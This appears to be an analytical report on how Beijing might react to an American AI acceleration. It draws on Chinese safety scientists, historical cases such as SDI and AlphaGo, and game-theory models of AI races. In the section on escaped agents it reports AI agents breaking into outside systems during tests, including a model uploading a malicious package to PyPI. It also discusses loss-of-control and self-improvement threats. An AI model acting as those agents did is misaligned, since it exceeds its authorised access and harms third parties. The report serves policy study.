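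Foreign scientists sometimes reach senior leaders too. On 24 July 2025 Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, met Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who often warns about AI, and other experts. Chen is a former president of Tsinghua and a member of the Politburo, which makes him one of the country's top two dozen leaders. He told them AI was a strategic priority for Shanghai's development and also spoke about governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The meeting gave the experts direct access to him, but it was public and photographed, so it was unlikely to change his mind.

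People who want faster AI development have at least as much access to China's leaders as the scientists who signed the red lines. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Li Qiang and Xi each met the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who wants to build artificial general intelligence. If American progress suddenly accelerated, the leaders would probably hear from company founders and the security services as well as from those scientists.

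### Have they changed policy?

Singer and colleagues think Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025 may reflect the influence of the group behind CnAISDA. They base this partly on his phrase "international public good", which resembles the wording of the scientists' Venice statement seven months earlier. But the scientists called AI safety a public good, whereas Xi applied the phrase to AI itself and went on to talk about helping poorer countries. China had also called vaccines a global public good in 2020, so his speechwriters could have found the expression without reading the Venice statement.

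Statements about self-improving AI are better evidence because they are more specific. The scientists proposed their red line on it in March 2024. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned at the Shanghai conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. The national standards committee TC260 has since used the same term in its safety framework. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American safety organisation MIRI, includes that passage.

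Zheng's warning also makes it more likely that Politburo members have heard about the danger, though it isn't publicly known whether he raised it in his lecture. He and TC260 may not have got the idea from the dialogues, since American laboratories have talked openly about automating their research. The proposal also became weaker in official documents. The scientists wanted to prohibit AI that could improve itself without approval, while TC260 asked for vigilance.

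The experts' influence on regulation is easier to trace, but it is slow. Xi asked for monitoring and emergency systems in 2025, four years after Xue Lan's committee issued its guidelines. Other officials also wanted such systems, so his request can't be credited to the committee alone.

The scientists have probably helped bring extreme risks into official discussion, and they now have an organisation that can speak about those risks abroad. There is no sign that they have persuaded Beijing to slow a frontier project or spend less on chips. Singer and colleagues likewise note that the leaders' immediate aim has been to promote AI for economic growth.

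### Do other Chinese researchers agree?

The dialogues can't show how common concern about extreme risks is, because the organisers chose whom to invite and people who dismiss those risks had little reason to come. The Carnegie programme that published the CnAISDA study uses fieldwork and Chinese-language sources, which are good for finding out who has influence but don't measure how common an opinion is.

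Surveys of Chinese AI experts are scarce, and an early one asked more about when AI would reach human-level abilities than about limits on AI. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues emailed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those contacted. Respondents who took their first degree in China gave a median of 28 years until there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for those who studied in the United States was 76 years.

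That is some evidence that Chinese researchers took very capable AI seriously before their government said much about it. But many of the respondents with Chinese degrees may have been working abroad, and all of them answered before modern language models existed. The question also didn't ask whether AI development should slow down. A researcher who expects human-level AI soon might want a pause or might want China to build it first.

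### Were they chosen to reassure foreigners?

A sceptic might say that Beijing lets these people speak because foreigners like what they hear. Fu Ying spent her career presenting China's position to other countries, and CnAISDA's main function is to represent the country abroad. Chinese scientists also depend on official tolerance to hold meetings like these, since the government could end their participation by refusing permission to travel or by warning their universities.

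Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risks started with scientists. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group in the late 2010s, well before China needed a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. They believe the experts in CnAISDA are genuinely worried about these risks. The scientists have also asked for much more than the government has, including red lines that would bind Chinese laboratories and an international body to help verify them. Beijing would probably have left these requests out if it had written the scientists' statements, because it would have to explain why it hadn't accepted them.

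They also make their case inside China. The dialogues publish their statements in Chinese, and Zheng gave his warning in Shanghai. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have little reason to let its own engineers and officials hear that AI might escape human control.

The experts could be sincere even if the government uses them for its own purposes. An expert who really fears losing control of AI will convince foreigners more than an official with a prepared statement. Beijing can benefit from that credibility without taking the expert's advice, so the scientists' sincerity is better evidence of which arguments Chinese leaders can hear than of what they will decide.

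If the United States sped up AI development, the Chinese scientists' greatest advantage would be their past work on the problem with foreign colleagues. If Xi wanted to propose a limit, they could quickly help his negotiators define self-improvement, choose tests and explain the proposal to Americans they know. Many of them could also help him race, since Yao trains some of China's best computer scientists and the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models as well as testing them.

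## How Beijing has reacted to earlier American advances

Chinese scientists could help Xi prepare either a limit or a race, and we can't tell from their statements which he would ask for. Chinese leaders' responses to earlier American advances are more direct evidence, because each time they had to decide how much the advance mattered to them. When they changed policy, they usually put more resources into the technology, and often asked for international limits at the same time. For several decades, nuclear weapons were the main exception.

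### Star Wars and the 863 programme

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Beijing could see the plan clearly because Reagan described it on television and Congress debated the budget in public. Neither Beijing nor American physicists could tell whether the technology would work. But China had only a few missiles that could reach the United States, so even an imperfect defense might have made them useless.

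Three years later, on 3 March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader. Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun had all worked on China's nuclear, missile or satellite programmes. They argued that SDI and similar projects elsewhere would push civilian technology forward too, and that China had to follow foreign research closely or fall further behind. Two days later, Deng wrote on the letter that officials should decide quickly. The Party and the government approved a programme that November and named it 863, after the year and month of the letter.

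Chinese officials planned to spend about 10 billion yuan over fifteen years, or roughly $2.9 billion at the 1986 exchange rate. The United States spent around $30 billion on SDI in its first decade. China divided its money among seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. It did not try to build its own missile shield, and its diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva called for a ban on weapons in space.

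This is an early example of pressing for limits while catching up. It also shows how quickly outside experts can persuade the leadership when they ask for more research. Andrew Yao, who helped start the safety dialogues, has similar prestige today, and a letter from him would probably reach Xi. But the four scientists asked Deng for something he already wanted, since modernising science was one of his main aims. SDI may have affected the timing of his decision more than the decision itself. A scientist who asked Xi to stop a frontier project would have a much harder case to make.

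### The nuclear race that China mostly avoided

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads a few years later, and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. China's stockpile stayed in the low hundreds, although its leaders knew roughly what the superpowers were building and had reason to fear both.

The political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued in 2010 that Mao and Deng saw little use for nuclear weapons beyond deterring an attack, so they were satisfied with a small force that could survive a first strike and hit back. Poverty and political turmoil also slowed the programme, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the arsenal still grew slowly after China became much richer in the 1990s and 2000s.

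China's restraint was its own choice, but it would accept formal limits only if the stronger countries went first. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join in disarmament after the Americans and Soviets had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. When the superpowers began to negotiate cuts of that size, Beijing demanded more, replacing the figure with vaguer language about drastic reductions.

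The restraint has since weakened. In 2021 researchers using satellite pictures found around 300 new missile silos under construction in northern and western China. The US Defense Department estimated that China's nuclear warheads numbered in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and expected the total to pass 1,000 by 2030. Fravel and two colleagues attribute much of this growth to Chinese fears that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could prevent China from retaliating. Other analysts think Xi wants the status of a great power, or protection against American nuclear threats in a war over Taiwan.

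If Fravel is right, China did eventually react to an American advance, but only when its leaders began to doubt that they had enough weapons. That was almost two decades after Washington withdrew, in 2002, from the treaty limiting missile defences. Xi could treat frontier AI the same way, aiming for models good enough to defend Chinese networks and run Chinese factories, whatever the Americans have. The comparison fails if a lead in automated research keeps growing, because models that were good enough might be far too weak within a year.

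### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a game that began in China. According to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, 280 million people in China watched. Sixteen months later the State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Kai-Fu Lee called the match China's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked Americans into spending more on science. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a profound impression on Chinese politicians. Their account is worth taking seriously because they knew some of the people involved.

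Chinese officials were already interested in AI before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed a national "China Brain" project in March 2015, and the cabinet included AI in a programme for the internet economy that July. The planning agency and other ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match, so they had probably started work before it. The Obama administration published its own reports on AI policy in late 2016, giving Chinese drafters another reason to hurry.

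AlphaGo probably led Beijing to expand and speed up an existing policy. Of these cases, this response came closest to open racing, because the plan set a date for overtaking everyone else. But the officials who wrote it focused on building a large AI industry rather than on beating DeepMind, and they included ethics and safety rules among the goals.

### Chip controls and ChatGPT

Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. Chinese leaders learned that they were behind in language models just after losing the easiest way to catch up, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Both events were public, and although OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, engineers and officials there could reach it through foreign connections and judge it for themselves.

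Chinese companies reacted to ChatGPT before the government did, and Baidu presented its own chatbot in March 2023. On 28 April, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. In the same sentence, it asked officials to guard against the risks. Regulators had published strict draft rules for chatbots earlier that month but softened them before July.

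Beijing responded separately to the American chip controls. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure projects in May 2023, and began to require export licences for gallium and germanium that August. In 2024 it put more money into domestic chips. Xi also launched his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

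Beijing again tried to catch up while asking for international rules. It didn't put its chips and engineers into one national project, even though ChatGPT had embarrassed its companies. It supported those companies partly because the economy was weak after three years of Covid restrictions, and the leadership had already begun to ease its campaign against technology companies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

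Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chinese officials could read what Anthropic and its partners published about the model, but they couldn't test it. In an American acceleration, laboratories might also withhold the models that matter most.

Chinese companies seemed to catch up quickly with some of Mythos's capabilities. In June, Zhipu (Z.AI) released a model that matched Mythos in some cybersecurity settings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Taiwanese site TechNews. Zhipu must have begun work on the model before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the two months between that announcement and Zhipu's release are better read as the size of the gap on these tasks than as the speed of a Chinese response.

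The Chinese government's reaction became clearer over the summer. In July the industry ministry warned of security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Romanian article that draws on the *Guardian* (Dima, 2026, *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI*). By August officials were worried that the United States could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons and were considering a list of countermeasures, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*.

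The officials also questioned why Anthropic had denied China access to Mythos for normal purposes. Their reported complaint suggests that they cared more about using such a model than about stopping anyone from building it. A country that wants to find flaws in its own power grid before foreign hackers do has a sensible reason for wanting access. The same access would help its hackers attack others, which is presumably why Anthropic refused.

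The Next Web reported that officials also wanted a "win-win" tone for the AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. But after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese developers who had stolen American technology, the Commerce Ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" in response.

### The agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In one case Claude wrote a malicious program and uploaded it to PyPI, a public software library, and the program reached 15 real systems.

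The Chinese security company 360 upgraded its product Tulongfeng the next day. 环球网's *360升级“中国版Mythos”图龙锋，应对AI攻防新风险* (2026) presents it as a "Chinese Mythos" that can deal with new risks of AI attack and defence. The accidents were partly a sales opportunity for 360. It doesn't speak for the Politburo, but the company's reaction illustrates how news of a dangerous American model can increase demand for a Chinese one.

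Officials took the danger seriously too. Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration warned about models that escape from tests on 1 September, about a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The national standards committee issued its new safety framework later that month. Neither step stopped a Chinese laboratory from training a model. But Wang named the accident that had just happened, rather than a general need for "controllable" AI, which suggests that American failures can make Chinese regulators more precise about loss of control.

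Beijing also used American safety problems to argue about the terms of its talks with Washington. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account connected to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that before any "substantive" discussion the United States had to prove its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Such accounts are often used to try out hard positions before negotiations. Still, the condition was about equal obligations, so Washington could have agreed and asked for audits in Hangzhou, which would have been awkward for Beijing.

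China's ambassador to Russia, Zhang Hanhui, told the Russian news agency TASS in an undated interview, relayed by Rambler, that the pursuit of profit had left American AI without control. His examples were chatbots that gave life-threatening advice and a man who used ChatGPT to plan an explosion in Las Vegas. These are cases of bad products and misuse, which Chinese content rules already address. He was also speaking to a Russian audience that likes to hear American companies criticised.

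### September 2026: an American call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories had to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Unlike in the other cases, the American move was a proposal to hold back, though it came from companies that were ahead and had no authority over American policy.

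Amodei accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He wanted the United States to keep its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, distillation and the use of data centres abroad. In his plan, democratic countries would keep their lead and then try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

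The Foreign Ministry replied on Monday 14 September. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance." He added that this served no one's interest and asked all parties to work together. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Guo was therefore defending China against an accusation, and he gave no opinion on whether AI should develop more slowly.

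The Commerce Ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. In fact, Trump rejected a slowdown almost at once, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The ministry was already angry with Washington because three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying the week before.

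The tabloid *Global Times* had published an editorial on Sunday that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said his real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. It also argued that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editors thus accepted that AI might escape control and used that danger to argue for a bigger Chinese role, but they didn't explain how this would make an American model safer.

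Several Chinese researchers expanded on the criticism in the same newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, said the American companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into permanent barriers for others.

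At least one of these objections would apply even if Washington let China buy every chip it wanted. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that more testing, outside audits and compliance rules would hurt latecomers most, because those in the lead could afford them. If Beijing's negotiators agree with him, they might resist a slowdown on almost any terms until Chinese companies had caught up.

### Chen Yixin's essay

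On the day of the *Global Times* editorial, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* calls it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about the technology. The essay doesn't mention the American calls to slow down. Chen had probably written it earlier, and there is no sign that anyone coordinated the timing.

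His views matter because his ministry would probably supply much of Beijing's intelligence about an American acceleration. He described six risks, as summarised by the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao:

- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and threaten the Party's rule.
- AI could make cyberattacks cheaper and easier, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
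- Foreign spies could collect more data, and Chinese users could leak secrets by typing them into foreign AI products.
- Countries with an advantage in AI could use export controls, technical standards and closed models to hold others back.
- AI could disrupt the way the state governs society.
- Armies that use better algorithms could gain the initiative on the battlefield.

The six dangers in this summary come mostly from foreigners who use AI against China or keep it from China. None is an AI system that acts outside human direction. The American newspaper World Journal draws the same contrast with American warnings that AI might escape control. The French magazine Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) likewise concludes that the Party worries most about losing political control.

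Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and wrote that cybersecurity was entering an age of "fully automated attack and defense". Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using the models against China. He treated Mythos mainly as a capability that other countries had.

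As remedies, Chen proposed closer supervision and more research on chips, development software and other core technologies, along with more data and computing infrastructure. Supervision would include a monitoring platform, early warnings and regular advice to companies and government offices. He also wanted officials to study where AI was heading and judge the potential risks of new technologies. In Cowhig's translation (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), Chen treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

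Kyle Chan of Brookings saw the warning as part of a wider view that Beijing must move faster, using AI to find weaknesses in its own systems and defend against new attackers. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought Chen was setting limits before the September talks. In his view, Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries and will never give up political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement.

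One essay in a magazine for cyber officials is too little evidence for Gao's "never". A minister of state security routinely writes about hostile forces, and the Foreign Ministry would have described the same technology differently. But Chen's proposals fit Chan's interpretation well. If Chen's ministry reported that American laboratories had automated their research, it would probably present this as a growing threat from abroad and recommend stronger Chinese models and defences.

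### Did Beijing reject slowing down, or the terms?

The September statements can be read in two ways. Beijing may have rejected any slowdown, because it wants Chinese AI to advance quickly whatever the Americans do, or it may have rejected only a slowdown that would have left the United States ahead.

Chinese officials and commentators mostly criticized the terms, objecting to the chip controls, to the claim that Chinese leadership would be dangerous, and to rules that Americans would write. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Before the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Amodei instead put the slowdown and the chip controls in one essay, so Beijing couldn't easily welcome the slowdown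 without seeming to accept the controls.

Beijing also kept talking to Washington. Less than two weeks after the essay, Xi and Trump agreed on another round of the AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

On the other hand, Beijing could have made a counter-offer through Guo to discuss slowing down if the United States dropped its chip controls and opened its laboratories to the same checks. That would have carried little risk, since Trump was certain to refuse, and it would have embarrassed Washington. Guo instead asked for the "open and inclusive development of AI". Liu Dian similarly objected to safety rules that burden latecomers.

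Beijing's words better fit the reading that it objected to the terms, but a government determined to race would have had good reason to say the same things, since attacking an unfair offer is easier than admitting that it would refuse a fair one. Nobody with authority over American policy had made China an offer, so the events of September 2026 can't show how Beijing would answer one.

At least one Chinese academic analysis has taken the idea of conditional restraint more calmly. The analysis, from Fudan University, examined an Anthropic report that proposed a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify one another's compliance. The analysts described the proposal accurately and understood that both China and the United States would have to take part, but they also saw the report as marketing, part of Anthropic's long effort to build a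 "safety narrative" for itself.

### Pauses and self-improving AI

*Global Times* didn't believe that the American laboratories were slowing down. Its longer article on 18 September listed Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power, including a $35 billion deal with Lambda and a $45 billion one with Nscale, and the company's plans to sell shares to the public. The article also cited OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Its passage on OpenAI didn't mention that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks in August, which Axios had reported.

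The newspaper had a motive to be unfair, but any rival government would naturally be suspicious. Chinese officials can see an American company signing contracts for compute, but they have to take its word that it has stopped a training run. So a voluntary pause in California would do little to persuade Beijing to hold back unless someone Beijing trusted could check it.

The national standards committee warned about self-improving AI in its September framework, which suggests that Beijing's technical bodies are taking claims about it more seriously. It would be hard to show that American announcements prompted the warning, since Chinese scientists had discussed the danger for years.

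Some prominent Chinese scientists are doubtful about AI in general. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, has complained that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, has described the field as "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, quotes both men. Neither remark was about automated research. But if American companies claimed that their models were now doing most of the research, advisers like these could tell the Politburo that the claim was sales talk, which might delay Beijing's reaction by several months.

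### Comparing the cases

These cases are too few to support a rule, and people remember most of them because China responded. OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT released in 2020, for example, led to no national plan and rarely appears in lists like this one. Each response also had other causes, such as Deng's wish to modernise science or a weak economy in 2023. China's leaders, wealth and position in technology also changed between 1983 and 2026.

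The delays seem to get shorter, from three years after SDI to five months after ChatGPT, but they are hard to compare because the reactions include a letter from scientists, a national plan and one sentence from the Politburo. It's safer to say that Beijing has reacted fastest to advances that everyone could see. An acceleration inside American laboratories might stay hidden until its results reached the market or Chinese networks.

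No American advance in the older cases made a technology look so dangerous that China capped its own work on it. China's small nuclear arsenal is the closest example of restraint, but Mao and Deng kept it small because they thought a few weapons were enough.

| American move | What Beijing could see | Delay | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI, 1983 | A public plan with uncertain technology | 3 years to the scientists' letter, 8 more months to the programme | Catching up across several fields while calling for a ban on space weapons |
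| Nuclear build-up from the 1960s | Thousands of warheads | Several decades before rapid growth | Restraint by choice, with formal limits only after superpower cuts; rapid growth since about 2020 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | A televised match | 16 months to the national plan | Racing, though mainly to build a broad industry |
| Chip controls and ChatGPT, 2022 | Published rules and a public product | About 5 months to the Politburo's statement | Catching up, with domestic rules and a call for global ones |
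| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Published claims about a model it couldn't test | 3 to 5 months to the reported official reactions | Security warnings, possible countermeasures and a complaint about access |
| Escaped agents, July 2026 | Company disclosures | About a month to Wang Lihong's warning | Calls for vigilance and new guidance, but no halt to training |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | A private proposal that kept chip controls | 2 days | Rejection of the proposal without a counter-offer, followed by more talks |

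## When it would pay China to match an American acceleration

In most of the earlier cases, Chinese leaders had little reason to fear that a new American technology would harm China by accident. But if AI systems doing AI research drove an American acceleration, a loss of control in California could also hurt people in Shanghai. Whether China would benefit from racing depends on how its leaders weigh that danger against the harm of falling behind. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make this comparison exact.

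### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Promises to hold back mean little, because each side gains by breaking them. In an assurance game, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Both countries holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, so which one occurs depends largely on whether each trusts the other to hold back.

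In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two equally strong countries choosing between normal and accelerated development, where acceleration by either harms both. The size of that harm determines which game they are in. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second, and that a country accelerating alone finishes first 70% of the time instead of 50%. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 20. If both governments put the harm below 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they put it above 20, joint restraint becomes stable.

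Writers who disagree about which game describes the AI race often also disagree about what governments care about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because this definition subtracts nothing for a catastrophe, the prisoner's dilemma follows almost directly from it.

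*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the US and China are in an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reason that an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for could also provoke a war, escape control or let a few people seize power at home, so both governments should prefer that nobody builds it. The argument is persuasive only if Chinese leaders believe in those dangers.

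### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose Chinese leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and falling behind the United States as a loss of 10. Suppose also that if America races alone, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that hits China as well.

If China holds back, it expects to lose 10 from the possible catastrophe (10% of 100) and 9 from falling behind (90% of 10), so restraint is worth −19. Assume that racing too would halve China's loss from falling behind to 5. But a second hurried programme would probably raise the total risk of catastrophe (*p* in the table).

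| | America holds back | America races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | −2, at a 2% risk | −19, at a 10% risk |
| China races | 10 − 110*p* | −5 − 95*p* |

When America races, China does better by matching it as long as the total risk stays below about 14.7%. So China's leaders would accept up to 4.7 percentage points of extra risk to fall less far behind. If falling behind is worth −40 instead of −10, restraint is worth −46 and the limit rises to 32.5%.

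The choice is closer when America holds back. Joint restraint leaves a 2% risk, which is worth −2 to China. Racing alone, with a gain of 10 from its lead, is better for China than joint restraint only if the risk is below about 10.9%.

If a single racer creates a 10% risk, whichever country it is, China would get −1 by racing alone. That is slightly better than the −2 it would get by keeping an agreement to hold back, so it would be tempted to break one. At a 12% risk, racing alone would give it −3.2, and it would prefer to keep the agreement. But it would still match an American race if the total risk with both racing stayed below about 16.6%. A difference of two percentage points is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and nobody can estimate the danger of superintelligence that precisely.

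In the assurance game, Beijing could sincerely offer to hold back and then race if Washington refused. If China did race, that would therefore be poor evidence that Xi's earlier calls for human control were insincere.

None of the inputs is known. The easiest to study is how much racing would help China, because outsiders can estimate its chip supply. If a chip shortage meant that racing cut China's loss only from 10 to 9, the limit would fall from 14.7% to about 11%. American chip controls might make Chinese restraint more likely by making a race less useful to China. But they also make Beijing more suspicious of American offers, which the example leaves out.

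### Danger that China can't avoid by waiting

If China's own programme added nothing to the risk, the size of the loss from a catastrophe would not affect China's choice. In the example, China would face the same 10% chance of catastrophe whether it raced or held back, so racing would be 4.5 better than restraint even if the loss were a million instead of 100.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a much more detailed model around this effect. In his model, two rivals decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, but both suffer if the AGI causes a disaster. Each rival faces that shared disaster whether it deploys or waits, so a larger disaster does not make either one wait. He also argues that smaller accidents would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

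Tan's result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues partly because he considers a race already under way, while they consider governments that can still agree to hold back. Chinese leaders who learned late of an American acceleration would be closer to Tan's case.

But even a little added danger from a second programme could overturn his result. In the worked example, raising the harm assigned to a catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 lowers the limit from 14.7% to about 10.5%, which leaves China room for only half a percentage point of extra risk. A Chinese scientist might therefore help Xi most by telling him how much danger China's own programme would add. A Chinese laboratory could have an accident, or frighten the Americans into cutting their safety tests.

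Tan suggests sharing the winner's gains as one way to reduce the pressure to race. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a related bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The United States could offer China medicines or energy technology developed with advanced AI. China would then lose less by falling behind, but it would have to trust the United States to keep sharing even with a large lead.

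### A small or a large American lead

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

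The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's skill, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity. At that enmity, a leader 0.2 ahead takes precautions of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while a leader a full point ahead can be completely safe.

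On this view, a large American lead would be safer than a small one, because China would see little point in cutting corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less comforting result. It models two countries that each choose to pause or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. The weaker country sometimes wins by luck. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The thresholds below follow from its formulas when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

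| China's position | Cost at which it would join an American pause | Cost at which it would pause while America raced |
|---|---|---|
| Level with America | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Very far behind | 4.2 | 18.7 |

China would thus have to fear catastrophe more to hold back when it is far behind. Racing greatly improves its slim chance of winning and adds danger only if it wins, because in this model only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races. If they are right, an American pause meant to make everyone safer could tempt Beijing to catch up.

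The disagreement is largely about how much luck matters. In Armstrong's model the better-placed team always wins, whereas Roussel and colleagues give the trailing team some chance. China is currently several months behind, a gap small enough for a lucky discovery to close. If thousands of automated researchers kept widening the American lead, luck would matter less and it would make less sense for China to sprint.

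### Visible or hidden progress

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals whose skill can range from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither knows even its own skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A front-runner that sees its rival just behind has a strong reason to drop precautions. When the rivals are less hostile, openness can be safer.

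In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model and narrowed this finding. Openness is riskier than secrecy only when small leads are likely to decide the race. Otherwise, openness tends to reduce the danger, because countries may discover that they are far apart and compete less.

Their historical examples show how both hidden and visible progress can lead to a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' four. In the satellite race, by contrast, everyone could see Sputnik and the two countries were close. The United States gave its own programme higher priority and launched a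 satellite four months after Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they aren't an independent test of it.

If the United States accelerated in secret, Chinese leaders might miss it and carry on as before. Or their intelligence service might exaggerate it, as the US Air Force exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, and lead them to speed up. The planned incident channel covers only accidents, so it would do little to correct either mistake. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of American export controls, argues that if Beijing or Washington believes the other is ahead, that belief may matter more than who actually is.

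A visible acceleration would also remove some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues find that this doubt makes pausing more attractive, because a country may be racing for something it can't build. If American laboratories proved that automated research worked, Chinese officials who had dismissed it as sales talk would have less reason to wait.

### Sabotage instead of racing

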